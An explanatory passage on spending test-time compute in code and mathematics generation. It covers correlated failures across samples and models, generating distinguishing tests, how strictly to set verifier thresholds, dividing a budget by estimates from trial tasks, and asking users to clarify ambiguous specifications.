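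A model's average accuracy can make extra samples look more useful than they are. A Llama model averaged 27% accuracy per sample on 128 mathematics problems. Ten samples included a correct answer on 61% of the problems, compared with the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. Switching half the samples to a second model also often helps less than expected, since models fail on the same problems. For one pair, Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if the models' failures were independent.

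If the programs that pass the tests still behave in several different ways, the next step is better tests. The most useful inputs are those on which two of these programs give different outputs, as in *S\**, because at least one of the two must be wrong.

A reviewer is most useful when the tests are weak and nobody can improve them. How strictly to apply the review depends on how many candidate fixes there are. On SWE-bench Verified, discarding every fix that a verifier scored below 0.5 lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was only one fix per task, because a correct fix that was discarded had no replacement. A lenient threshold worked with two fixes, and a stricter one worked with four or more. A scorer that works on one kind of task can fail on another. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score from several judges and reward models gave 86% to 93% accuracy on mathematics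 problems, well above the result from the judges' votes, but it did worse than a single judge on science questions.

People who face many similar tasks can measure these quantities. Iyengar estimated them from a small set of tasks with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task, and used the formula to divide a budget between samples, models and checks. In every setting, the best version of the method came within about 0.8 points of the best division in hindsight. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. The trial tasks have to resemble the later ones, and the estimates need redoing when the model changes.

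None of these options resolves an ambiguous request. Menet and colleagues prove that when a description doesn't settle the intended behaviour, some expected error remains however often the model runs its code and receives the results. They propose estimating this remaining error and asking the user for clarification when it is large. In the invented pool, if the task had said "second-largest value" without "distinct", both 4 and 5 would be defensible outputs for `[5, 5, 4]`, and only the user could say which one they wanted.
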